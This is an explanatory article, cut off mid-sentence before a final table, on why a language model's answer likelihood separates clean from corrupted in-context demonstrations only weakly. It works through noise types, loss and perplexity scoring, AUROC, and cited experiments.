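# Why a language model's likelihood of an answer fails to separate correct from corrupted in-context demonstrations

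## Demonstrations, corrupted answers and how likelihood is scored

In-context learning means giving a language model a task by putting solved examples in its prompt, without changing the model's weights. Each example, called a demonstration, consists of a question and its answer. To sort financial news by tone, for instance, someone can write three sentences, each followed by "Positive", "Neutral" or "Negative", and then add a fourth with no label. The model will usually continue with one of the three words.

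Demonstrations usually come from a pool of question-answer pairs, often thousands of them, from which a program picks a handful for each new question. The program may pick at random, or it may use TopK, a common method that turns every question into a vector and takes the pairs whose questions are closest to the new one. Neither method checks the answers. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation* that the usual selection methods look only at the questions and assume the answers are correct.

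In-context demonstrations often include some wrong answers. One way to filter these out is to compute the probability a language model assigns to each answer and drop the improbable ones. This works less well than one would expect, because the scores of right and wrong answers overlap heavily.

### Where wrong answers come from

Some wrong answers in a demonstration pool come from crowd workers who slip or don't know the answer. Others come from models such as GPT-4, which researchers also use to write answers. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) also lists faulty preprocessing and automatic collection, such as web scraping, as sources of errors. An example is clean if its answer is correct for its question and noisy if it isn't.

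Gao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of noise. Irrelevant noise is a wrong answer unrelated to the question, which a distracted annotator might enter by mistake. Relevant noise is a wrong but plausible answer, which an annotator with partial knowledge of the subject might give. Their example pairs a short passage, in which cells make up tissues and tissues make up organs, with a question about the smallest unit of the organ. "Cells" is the clean answer, "Earth" is irrelevant noise and "tissues" is relevant noise.

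They then tried each version as a demonstration for Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. The test question asked for the smallest structural and functional units of living things. The model answered "Cells" after the clean demonstration, "Earth" after the irrelevant one and "tissues" after the relevant one. It copied the demonstration's answer every time, even though the test question's passage contained the right answer.

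Liang, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Debiasing for Noisy In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, give more examples of the same kind:

| Question | Clean | Irrelevant noise | Relevant noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many sperm does it take to fertilize an egg? | 1 | open clusters | 3 |
| What was the name of the streaming service? | Tidal | village | Spotify |
| Who is the mother in *How I Met Your Mother*? | Tracy McConnell | Moreirense F.C. | Barney Stinson is the mother |
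| Where are the NFL Redskins from? | Washington Redskins | the Bee Gees | Los Angeles, California |

Both groups of researchers create the errors themselves by corrupting a chosen share of a dataset they treat as correct. For irrelevant noise, they paste in an answer from a different task, and for relevant noise, they have ChatGPT write something related but false. They therefore know exactly which examples are noisy, but ChatGPT's errors may not resemble the mistakes people make. A "clean" answer is just the one in the dataset, and it can still be poor. For example, "Washington Redskins" counts as a clean answer to a question about where the Redskins are from.

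### Whether wrong demonstrations do harm

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) raised the possibility that wrong demonstrations do no damage, which would leave little reason to filter them. The researchers tested six models, from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on classification and multiple-choice tasks. They put 16 demonstrations in each prompt and replaced every answer with one drawn at random from the permitted labels. Scores fell by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. They argue that demonstrations mainly show the model which labels are allowed, what the inputs look like and how to lay out a reply, all of which random labels convey about as well as correct ones.

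Random labels are a mild test, because in a two-way task they are right half the time. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification, though it still did better than with no demonstrations. In *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) directly challenged the 2022 result. On six text classification datasets, the gap between all-correct and all-wrong labels was 8.5 points for GPT2-Large and 17.9 for the larger GPT-J. They tested only three models, which is weak evidence for a trend with size, but the results suggest that robustness to wrong labels was partly due to the models being small.

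Text generation, where the answer is free text rather than a choice from a list of labels, did much worse. Gao and colleagues tested the chat version of Llama-2-7B and scored it by exact match, the percentage of outputs identical to the reference answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, with TopK selection, it scored 20.25 with a clean pool, 5.90 when 60% of the pool was irrelevant noise, and 8.50 when 60% was relevant noise. Liang and colleagues later repeated the test with Llama-2-7B and found a smaller but still large fall, from 17.40 to 9.33 with irrelevant noise and 12.33 with relevant noise.

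In Gao and colleagues' noisy pools, eight demonstrations mostly did worse than two, and TopK lost most of its advantage over random selection. They found a similar pattern when they returned to classification with a smaller model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, where noise barely affected performance with random selection but seriously reduced it with TopK. A plausible explanation is that the model is most likely to copy an answer when the demonstration's question resembles the one it has to answer. If so, part of the disagreement with Min and colleagues, who sampled demonstrations at random, comes from how each group chose them.

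The harm isn't uniform, either. On GeoQuery, a code-generation task, random selection from a pool with 60% relevant noise cost less than two points.

All of these models are old, but evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly suggests that newer models don't ignore bad examples either.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight demonstrations on each of eight classification datasets. Average accuracy was 69.5% with no demonstrations, 79.3% with correct ones, and 52.8% with every label systematically switched. Switched demonstrations were therefore worse than none, and accuracy fell further as their number grew. On sentiment tasks, one switched demonstration lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40.

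The number of demonstrations also matters for worked reasoning problems. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept the reasoning in each demonstration correct and replaced only the final answer. Accuracy hardly changed with four or five such demonstrations, but with 40 it dropped by nearly half on school arithmetic and date problems. It fell most on a yes-or-no task about coin flips, where the models could learn to reverse the answer. This is evidence against the idea that tasks with few possible answers are safe from corrupted demonstrations.

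A single corrupted demonstration can cause wrong answers when the model has no prior knowledge to rely on. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, used tasks that models can solve only from the prompt, such as working out which arithmetic operation an invented symbol stands for. They corrupted one demonstration and left the majority correct. Accuracy in four Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, fell by 16 points on average and by 58 in the worst case. It still fell with seven correct demonstrations and one corrupted one. On the arithmetic task, 81% of the errors that the corruption introduced in Qwen3-4B's answers followed the operation in the corrupted demonstration. The tasks are designed so that prior knowledge can't help, so these figures are probably near the upper end of the damage one corrupted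 demonstration can do.

The most relevant result for the strongest models comes from *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, September 2026). Each of its 3,500 test items has several demonstrations that consistently apply a false rule, such as a pseudoscientific version of a physical law, and a final question with a known true answer. A model's score is the share of true answers among its replies that matched either the truth or the false rule. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.08%, and five other models ranged from 44.78% (Kimi K3) down to 13.56% (Gemini 3.5 Flash). In a separate test on the Qwen3 base models, the demonstrations misled the models more than the written statement of the false theory did. Removing the demonstrations from the prompt raised the score by about 30 points on average, while removing the statement raised it by under 8.

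Li and colleagues distinguish their items from ordinary label noise because their demonstrations all agree with one another, unlike a pool with scattered mistakes. The wording of the prompts also suggests that the rule is someone's private theory without ever calling it false, so following the rule may sometimes be a reasonable interpretation of what the user wants. None of the four recent experiments tests a frontier model on a randomly corrupted pool. The case for filtering is therefore strong for small open models and somewhat weaker for the largest ones, where it rests on evidence from a related problem. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) found that correct demonstrations can also lower accuracy, so removing the errors wouldn't make a prompt safe.

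### Scoring an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The model doesn't have to generate any text to score an existing answer. We give it the question and the answer, then read off the probability it assigned to each token in the answer.

Write x for the question and y for an answer of T tokens. The answer loss is the average negative log-probability per token:

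L(y|x) = −(1/T) × Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the T tokens of the answer. A low loss means the model found the answer easy to predict. Dividing by T stops a long answer from scoring badly merely for being long. The unconditional loss, L(y), is the same average with the question left out, so it measures how predictable the answer is as a bare string of text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. It can be read as the number of equally likely options the model was in effect choosing between at each token.

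Take a three-token answer and some made-up probabilities:

| Text scored | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Average loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, after the question | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 2.23 |
| Right answer, no question | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.74 | 15.5 |
| Wrong answer, after the question | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.20 | 3.33 |

In the first row, the negative natural logarithms are 1.61, 0.69 and 0.11. They add up to 2.41, so their mean is 0.80, and e to the power 0.80 is 2.23. The second row shows how much the question helps, because without it the first token is almost impossible to guess. In the third row, the model gives the wrong answer a lower overall probability only because of its first token. The second token is slightly more probable than its counterpart in the right answer, and the third is equally probable.

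Perplexity figures mean little unless one knows which text they cover. Liang and colleagues score only the answer, given the question. Gao and colleagues join the question and answer and average over all the tokens. Suppose the question above has 12 tokens with an average loss of 3. Over all 15 tokens, the average loss is then 2.56 with the right answer and 2.64 with the wrong one, and the perplexities are 12.9 and 14.0. Including the question shrinks the gap in average loss from 0.40 to 0.08, although the probability the model assigns to each answer hasn't changed.

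AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of how well a score separates noisy from clean examples across a whole pool. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen noisy example gets a worse score than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose two clean answers have losses of 0.8 and 1.5, and two noisy ones have losses of 1.2 and 2.0. The noisy answer has the higher loss in three of the four possible clean-noisy pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC needs no cut-off, which makes it good for comparing scores, but for the same reason it doesn't measure how many clean examples a particular filter would throw away.

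### The assumption behind the filter

Filtering by likelihood rests on the idea that a wrong answer is harder for the model to predict than a right one. Gao and colleagues argue for it from co-occurrence: "Earth" seldom appears near "cells" and "organ" in ordinary text, so a model trained on such text should give it a low probability there. Liang and colleagues put the assumption formally. If y* is the correct answer to x and ỹ is a wrong one, then

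L(y*|x) < L(ỹ|x)

The co-occurrence argument is clearly better suited to irrelevant noise. "Tissues" appears near "cells" and "organ" all the time.

The inequality also compares two answers to the same question, but each question in a pool has only one answer. A filter that ranks the whole pool has to compare "Earth", an answer to a question about organs, with "Tidal", an answer to a question about streaming services. This works only if noisy answers have higher losses than clean answers to different questions, which is a stronger condition than the inequality.

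## Scoring a pool and measuring the overlap

One scoring run and a sample of examples whose answers a person has verified are enough to check whether likelihood separates clean from noisy answers in a particular pool.

### Running the model over the pool

The first step is to choose a prompt format. For Natural Questions, Liang and colleagues use a bare template of "Question:", the question, "Answer:" and the answer. For SciQ, a set of science questions, they put a supporting passage before the question, and for the reading-comprehension set SQuAD they put the passage after it. The choice of template probably matters less than using the same one throughout. After "Answer:", a model may give "Cells", "cells" and "It is cells." quite different probabilities, although all three are right, so it helps to make capitalization, full stops and spacing consistent before scoring.

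The script then runs the model once on each question together with its given answer, and computes L(y|x) from the answer's tokens alone. This requires access to the model's probabilities for text it didn't write, which in practice usually means using an open model.

Scoring a pool takes little compute. Liang and colleagues used pools of 1,261 to 20,000 examples, and each of their experiments took less than half an hour on one graphics card, including steps well beyond scoring. The results are also stable. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reran an evaluation that picks the most probable answer to each question, and the reruns matched the original choices on at least 99.5% of items in two benchmarks.

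Average loss and perplexity rank the answers identically. As *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) points out, taking the exponential of the loss leaves the order unchanged, so both scores have the same AUROC. Their histograms differ, because losses of 1, 2 and 3 become perplexities of 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. Losses are easier to plot, since a few very improbable answers would stretch a perplexity axis and squash everything else into the first few bars.

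The last step is to draw a random sample from the pool, have someone check each answer, and plot the losses of the clean and noisy examples on the same axis. The sample has to be random because checking only the high-loss examples would miss the noisy answers with low losses, which are the ones that would get past the filter.

The sample also has to contain enough noisy examples. With 100 clean and 100 noisy examples and an AUROC of about 0.7, the usual approximation gives a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.07. If only a tenth of the pool is noisy, a random sample of 200 contains about 20 noisy examples, and the margin grows to more than ±0.1.

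Swapping answers between questions to make noisy examples produces irrelevant noise, which is easier to detect than plausible errors. The resulting AUROC will probably be higher than it would be on a pool whose real errors are plausible.

### Which text to score

Gao and colleagues compute perplexity over both the question and the answer, so a short answer to a long question affects the score very little.

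Suppose question A has 40 tokens with an average loss of 3.0, and its right answer has two tokens with an average loss of 1.0. A two-token wrong answer has an average loss of 4.0, which makes it about 400 times less probable than the right one. Averaged over question and answer together, the loss is (40 × 3.0 + 2 × 1.0) / 42 = 2.90 with the right answer and (40 × 3.0 + 2 × 4.0) / 42 = 3.05 with the wrong one. The gap in average loss shrinks from 3.00 to 0.14. For two answers of the same length, averaging over the whole text multiplies the gap by the answer's share of the tokens, here 2 in 42.

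The shrinking would do no harm if every question contributed the same amount, because the ranking would stay the same. But some questions are harder to predict than others. Question B in the table below is also 40 tokens long, with a slightly higher average loss of 3.2:

| Example | Question loss | Answer length | Answer loss | Whole-text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A, right answer | 3.0 | 2 tokens | 1.0 | 2.90 |
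| Question A, wrong answer | 3.0 | 2 tokens | 4.0 | 3.05 |
| Question B, right answer | 3.2 | 2 tokens | 1.0 | 3.10 |
| Question A, long wrong answer | 3.0 | 8 tokens | 2.0 | 2.83 |

Question B's right answer gets a worse whole-text score than question A's wrong one. Any question with an average loss above 3.15 would have the same effect, so slightly unusual wording in the question can outweigh a wrong answer being 400 times less likely than the right one.

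The last row shows a different failure that can occur even when two examples share a question. The long wrong answer has twice the answer loss of the right one, but the lowest whole-text loss in the table. Its tokens are easier to predict than the question's, so having more of them lowers the average. ChatGPT's wrong answers can easily follow this pattern. For example, "Barney Stinson is the mother" is longer than "Tracy McConnell", and most of its extra words are predictable.

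Supporting passages further reduce the answer's share of the text. With a 150-token passage before question A, the two answer tokens would make up about 1% of the total.

Gao and colleagues plotted whole-text perplexity for clean and noisy examples from four datasets, using Llama-2-7B. The noisy examples had higher perplexity on average, and irrelevant noise scored slightly higher than relevant noise, as the co-occurrence argument predicts. But the researchers call the shift "marginal" and conclude that perplexity isn't a good way to tell the two groups apart. They attribute the poor separation mainly to differences in difficulty between questions. The question's tokens must also dilute the difference somewhat, which scoring the answer alone would avoid.

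One argument for including the question is that a garbled question raises the whole-text score but may not raise the answer loss. For detecting wrong answers, though, scoring the answer alone is clearly better. *Corrupted but Not Broken* (2025) also uses the answer loss as a sign of corruption in training data for models that take both images and text.

### The overlap in answer loss

Liang and colleagues scored only the answer, plotting L(y|x) for clean and noisy examples from Natural Questions, and found that the two distributions overlap heavily. They consider it almost impossible to tell from this value alone whether an example is clean.

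Their evidence is a histogram. They don't report an AUROC, which model produced the scores, or what kind of noise the pool contained. A histogram with heavy overlap could correspond to an AUROC of 0.6 or 0.8, which would make quite a difference to someone deciding whether to filter.

Another of their results does set a limit. They report how much their corrected score improves on the raw answer loss for Natural Questions with 40% relevant noise, but only as a difference in AUROC. Since no AUROC can exceed 1, subtracting the improvement from 1 gives the highest value the raw loss could have had:

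| Model | Improvement in AUROC | Highest possible AUROC of the raw loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 0.216 | 0.784 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.140 | 0.860 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.148 | 0.852 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.118 | 0.882 |

The raw loss reaches these ceilings only if the corrected score is perfect, so its true values are almost certainly lower. For example, if the corrected score's AUROC were 0.9, the raw loss's AUROC would be 0.68 with GPT-Neo-1.3B and 0.78 with Mistral-7B.

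Overlapping scores can still be useful. From about 100 candidates, Gao and colleagues chose the examples with the lowest whole-text perplexity as demonstrations. With TopK selection and 60% irrelevant noise, this raised Llama-2-7B's average exact-match score over four question-answering datasets from 18.08 to 31.79. With 60% relevant noise, the gain was smaller, from 29.55 to 33.88. With a clean pool, it lowered the score from 44.00 to 40.57, presumably because it favoured the most predictable examples over the most relevant ones.

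That is a good result for a score whose distributions for clean and noisy examples differ only marginally. The procedure probably works because it needs only a handful of examples from the low end, where clean ones are more common. Sorting the whole pool into clean and noisy examples is much harder because the filter must also classify all the examples in the middle.

### A test on 1,999 question-answer pairs

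Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report an AUROC for given answers in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They took 500 four-option questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and treated each option as a separate question-answer pair, which gave 500 correct pairs and 1,499 incorrect ones. They used Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, to score each pair by the average log-probability of the answer's tokens given the question. This score is L(y|x) with the sign reversed.

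The AUROC was 0.578, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Armstrong and colleagues call the task hallucination detection, but the answers come from the dataset rather than the model, so the task is close to screening a pool of demonstrations.

The researchers compared this with a score based on the model's hidden states. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that a layer produces for each token. They took 50 other questions with known answers and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each option, about two-thirds of the way through the layers. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state of the wrong answers from that of the right answer. They averaged these differences over the 50 questions to get a direction pointing from "wrong" to "right". To score a new pair, they measured how far its hidden state lies along that direction.

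This score had an AUROC of 0.693 on the same 1,999 pairs, so the model evidently contains some information about which answers are right that its output probabilities don't reflect. Even with this better score, right and wrong answers overlap a lot, and a cut-off at zero flags about 57% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. The score also requires labelled examples in the same format as the text being scored. When Armstrong and colleagues used it to choose among a model's free-form answers to trivia questions, accuracy fell slightly, from 36.0% to 35.3%.

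To see what these AUROC values mean for a filter, suppose that clean and noisy scores form two bell curves of equal width:

| AUROC | Where it comes from | Distance between the means | Area the curves share | Noisy examples caught if the filter discards 10% of clean ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.578 | Log-probability, ARC-Challenge | 0.28 standard deviations | 89% | 16% |
| 0.693 | Hidden-state direction, ARC-Challenge | 0.71 | 72% | 28% |
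| 0.784 | Ceiling for GPT-Neo-1.3B, Natural Questions | 1.11 | 58% | 43% |
| 0.882 | Ceiling for Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 1.68 | 40% | 65% |

Real distributions are skewed, so the percentages are only rough. At an AUROC of 0.578, a filter that removes a tenth of the clean examples removes only about a sixth of the noisy ones, which is hardly better than deleting a tenth of the pool at random. Even at the most generous upper bound, the filter would keep about a third of the noisy examples.

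ARC-Challenge is a hard test for likelihood. It contains only questions that a simple retrieval program and a word co-occurrence program both got wrong, and co-occurrence is the reason to expect wrong answers to be improbable. The wrong options are also exam distractors, written to sound right. A pool with careless or irrelevant errors should be easier to screen, so 0.578 is probably near the bottom of the range across pools. It is also a single result from one small model.

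The same experiments test the weaker assumption, that a right answer has a lower loss than a wrong answer to the same question. If this always held, picking the lowest-loss option would always give the right answer. Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct got 41.0% of the ARC-Challenge questions right this way, against 25% for guessing. In the other 59%, at least one wrong option was more probable per token than the right one. The ranking often fails within a single question, so comparing answers to different questions can't be the only difficulty.

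The 41% may understate how much science a model of this size has learned, because accuracy depends on the scoring method. *Measurement Artifacts* distinguishes between cloze scoring, in which the model is given one option at a time, and lettered scoring, in which it is given a list of options and can compare them before choosing a letter. Each question in a demonstration pool has only one answer, so cloze scoring is the fairer guide to how a filter would do.

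### Larger models and real errors

Armstrong and colleagues' results for five models only partly support the expectation that larger models, because they know more, have likelihoods that better separate right answers from wrong ones. The table shows how often the right answer had the lowest loss among the options. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

| Model | Parameters | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA |
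|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 35% | 33% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 41% | 31% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 billion | 44% | 39% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7 billion | 48% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 46% | 29% |

On the science questions, the larger model did better in both the Qwen and Llama families, by 7 and 11 points, a modest gain for five to eight times as many parameters. On TruthfulQA, the larger Qwen model scored about 9 points higher than the smaller one, while the larger Llama model did slightly worse. This inconsistency makes sense if the wrong answers are things people often write, since a better model of human text also predicts popular mistakes better.

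These comparisons within a question don't give the overlap across a pool. Liang and colleagues' figures come a little closer to measuring it. Their correction helped GPT-Neo-1.3B most and Mistral-7B least, and demonstrations cleaned with either model led to similar final scores. The simplest explanation is that the raw loss was already better in the larger model, but size can't be the only factor, because the correction also helped Llama-2-7B slightly more than it helped the much smaller Gemma-2B.

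On this evidence, scale probably narrows the overlap somewhat for factual questions but may not narrow it at all where the errors are popular misconceptions. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 8 billion parameters. The best models of 2026 contain far more knowledge, so these results are a poor guide to how much their scores would overlap. Anyone with access to a stronger model's token probabilities would learn more from running the check on a sample of their own pool than from relying on the figures above.

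The tests so far also use deliberate errors, either injected noise or exam distractors. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) looked for accidental errors in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. It compared several warning signals, computed from model probabilities, with expert reviews of 373 questions. The signals found flawed questions at a much higher rate than random inspection would, but they caught only 22% to 44% of the flaws.

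The experts marked 9 of the 373 questions as flawed, so those percentages amount to between two and four questions. The signals also differ from the answer loss, and such an audit looks for badly worded questions and damaged text as well as wrong answers. The result is therefore weak evidence about any exact rate. It does fit the other tests, in which likelihood helps a person decide where to look first but misses many of the errors.

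### Why confidence in a model's own answers is a different matter

A much larger literature tests whether a model's confidence reveals errors in its own answers. The AUROCs in these studies are often higher than 0.578, but they don't establish that likelihood can screen a pool of demonstrations, which is a different task. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), for example, perplexity detected errors in a Llama model's answers with an average AUROC of 0.78 across three question-answering datasets.

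That paper also shows that such figures can depend heavily on how answers are graded. With a Mistral model, the average AUROC was 0.777 when a word-overlap measure compared the answers with the references, and 0.635 when another language model judged them. The Llama average hardly changed. Similarly, if someone checking a sample from a pool marks an answer wrong because its wording differs from a reference, the AUROC will change even though the model's scores stay the same.

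Even with better labels, the two tasks would not be equivalent. A model usually generates answers to which it assigns high probability, so a study of its own answers contains few of the very improbable ones a careless annotator might enter. A model's own mistakes also tend to fall on questions that are hard for it, which makes confidence look like a better indicator of errors than it is.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) measured this second effect in the reasoning that models write before they answer. Each question had several attempts, some right and some wrong. The AUROC over all attempts is a weighted average of two parts:

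AUROC = (N_same × A_same + N_diff × A_diff) / (N_same + N_diff)

Here N_same is the number of right-wrong pairs in which both attempts answer the same question, and A_same is the share of those pairs in which the right attempt has the better score. N_diff and A_diff are the same quantities for pairs from different questions. For one measure of certainty, A_same was 0.583 and A_diff was 0.801. About 99% of the pairs came from different questions, so the overall AUROC was 0.799. A_diff was higher than A_same in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and measure.

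Most of that 0.799 comes from differences in question difficulty rather than from recognising wrong answers. A model is more certain on easy questions and also gets more of them right, so its certainty predicts correctness across questions. Among answers to the same question, the score is only slightly better than guessing.

In a demonstration pool with one answer per question, N_same is zero, so every comparison is between different questions. Whether this helps or hurts depends on which questions have wrong answers. When researchers corrupt a random 40% of a dataset, easy and hard questions are equally likely to end up with a wrong answer, so differences in difficulty only add scatter to the scores. Human annotators presumably make more mistakes on hard questions. If the model finds the same questions hard, the answer loss could do better on a naturally noisy pool than on an artificially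 corrupted one, but partly by flagging hard questions, including those with correct answers.

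## Why right and wrong answers get similar scores

Most of the overlap in scores comes from comparing answers to different questions, because some right answers are much harder to predict than others. The rest comes from wrong answers to which the model assigns a higher likelihood than the right answer to the same question, and that part is harder to fix.

### Easy and hard questions

Gao and colleagues explain the weak separation in their plots by splitting an example's perplexity into two parts. Inherent perplexity reflects how familiar the model is with the question and its correct answer. Matching perplexity is the extra perplexity a wrong answer adds, so it is zero for a clean example. Only matching perplexity depends on whether the answer is correct, but differences in inherent perplexity between examples can easily outweigh it. They point out that a maths question with a correct answer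 can have a higher perplexity than a question about daily life with an incorrect one.

They call the split "conceptual rather than mathematical". Perplexities don't add up in this way, but for the answer loss the split is exact. If y* is the right answer to question x and ỹ is the answer in the pool, then

L(ỹ|x) = L(y*|x) + [L(ỹ|x) − L(y*|x)]

L(y*|x) is the inherent part, and the bracketed term is the matching part. The equation is trivially true but doesn't help much in practice, because someone screening a pool doesn't know y* and can measure only the total.

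Suppose the right answer to an everyday question has a loss of 0.5 and a wrong one has a loss of 1.5. For a maths question, the losses are 3.0 and 4.0. The wrong answer's loss is 1.0 higher in both cases. But a cut-off at 2 keeps both everyday answers and discards both maths answers, so in effect it sorts the examples by subject.

The number of possible answers strongly affects how hard a right answer is to predict, apart from how difficult the question is. If a model has no information about a yes-or-no question, it can give each answer a probability of about 0.5, a loss of 0.7. If it has narrowed the author of a novel to twenty equally likely names, the right name has a probability of 0.05 and a loss of 3.0, counting the name as one token. The wrong answer to the yes-or-no question therefore scores far better than the right author, even though the model has learned something about the novel.

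"Difficulty" here means how hard the right answer is for a particular model to predict, which may have little to do with how hard the problem is to solve. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, found that a pretrained model's loss on the first 100 tokens of worked solutions correlated poorly with another language model's ratings of how hard the problems were. That isn't very surprising, since such solutions tend to begin by restating the problem.

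The likelihood of a correct answer can still be a good guide to which questions models get wrong. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) measures how strongly a small model favours the correct answer and uses this to predict other models' errors. On one set of questions, the AUROC was 0.699 when the small model had half a billion parameters and 0.867 when it had 14 billion. The measure concerns correct answers, so corrupted answers can't explain why it varies between questions. The improvement with size also gives little reason to expect larger models' scores to stop differing between questions.

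### A worked comparison

A simple model shows how much damage these differences can do:

score = difficulty of the question + penalty if the answer is wrong + other variation

"Other variation" means anything besides correctness that makes two answers to the same question score differently, such as their wording. Suppose that difficulty and other variation are both normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.5, that the penalty is 1, and that wrong answers are spread randomly across questions. These values are made up, but they are in the same units as the answer loss, so a penalty of 1 makes each token of a wrong answer about 2.7 times less probable on average.

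When a noisy example and a clean example have different questions, the noisy one scores 1 higher on average. Each score has a variance of 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5, so the difference between them (noisy minus clean) has a variance of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.24. The noisy example gets the worse score when this difference is above zero, which happens with probability Φ(1/2.24) = Φ(0.45) = 0.67, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is the AUROC for the pool.

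When a right and a wrong answer are to the same question, the difficulty is the same in both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The difference again averages 1, but its variance is only 2 × 0.5² = 0.5, so its standard deviation is 0.71. The right answer gets the better score with probability Φ(1/0.71) = Φ(1.41) = 0.92.

The model therefore prefers the right answer 92% of the time when it has both answers to compare, and yet the pool's AUROC is only 0.67. With an AUROC of 0.67, a filter that discards a tenth of the clean examples would catch about 26% of the noisy ones. Changing the assumptions one at a time shows what this depends on:

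| Change to the model | AUROC across questions | Right answer beats wrong one on the same question |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.67 | 92% |
| Other variation removed completely | 0.68 | 100% |
| Variation in difficulty halved | 0.78 | 92% |
| Noisy questions harder by 1 on average | 0.81 | 92% |
| Noisy questions easier by 1 on average | 0.50 | 92% |

Making the model perfect at comparing two answers to the same question barely changes the AUROC, but halving the spread in difficulty between questions raises it by 0.11. If that spread stayed the same, the penalty for a wrong answer would need to be nearly three times as large to reach an AUROC of 0.9.

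In the last two rows, errors no longer occur at random. When they occur mostly on hard questions, the filter looks better than it is. When annotators make mistakes mostly on easy questions, perhaps because they stop paying attention, the filter can be useless even though the model usually prefers the right answer.

### Evidence for the two kinds of comparison

The closest measured parallel concerns grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a sentence's probability depends both on how likely anyone is to express its meaning and on whether it is grammatical. Meaning therefore affects a sentence's probability much as question difficulty affects an answer's likelihood in a pool of demonstrations. For example, GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to the grammatical "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The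 moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about more than one moon.

In one study, GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B scored sentences from five English datasets. With all the sentences pooled, no version of the score separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences with an AUROC above 0.75. In matched pairs, which differ in grammar but hardly at all in meaning, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. The log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were also strongly correlated, as one would expect if most of the variation comes from something the two sentences share.

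Hu and colleagues argue that the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences should overlap even if a model has learned the grammar well. They were answering critics who argue that, if probability reflected a model's knowledge of grammar, some threshold should separate the two groups. The same argument applies to a pool of demonstrations, so heavy overlap between the scores of correct and corrupted ones is weak evidence that the model doesn't know the answers.

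A high AUROC can be equally misleading because most of it can come from differences in difficulty, as in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Bulut reconstructed a published method for predicting, from the first few tokens of a model's reasoning, whether its answer will be correct. After four tokens, the AUROC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496, about chance, among attempts at the same problem. On another 192,000 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, a measure of problem difficulty that ignored the solution text had an AUROC of 0.873.

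Token probabilities did little better in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), which tested a model of 2.6 billion parameters on logic puzzles. The probabilities of the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.530. Adding six facts about the question, such as its length and the number of proof steps, raised the AUROC to 0.681. Those facts can't help choose between two answers to the same question, and the combined predictor picked the right answer in only 52% of same-question pairs.

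Question difficulty inflates the AUROC in these studies and lowers it in a randomly corrupted pool. In both cases, an AUROC measured across questions is a poor guide to whether the model gives a right answer a higher likelihood than a wrong answer to the same question.

Real data on given answers suggest that the 92% in the worked comparison is too high. In Armstrong and colleagues' test on ARC-Challenge, the AUROC across questions was 0.578, and the right option had the lowest loss in 41.0% of the four-option questions. Under the same simple model, that 41.0% implies that the right option has a lower loss than any single wrong option about 65% of the time. The 65% is consistent with the AUROC of 0.578 if difficulty varies about 1.7 times as much as everything else.

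On that estimate, removing every difference in difficulty would raise the AUROC from 0.58 to about 0.65. This is a rough calculation from one small model on a hard test, but it suggests that much of the overlap in scores would remain in that setting.

### How a wrong answer wins on its own question

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give a good example. They asked Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, so "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" are both right, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table converts their length-adjusted probabilities into average losses:

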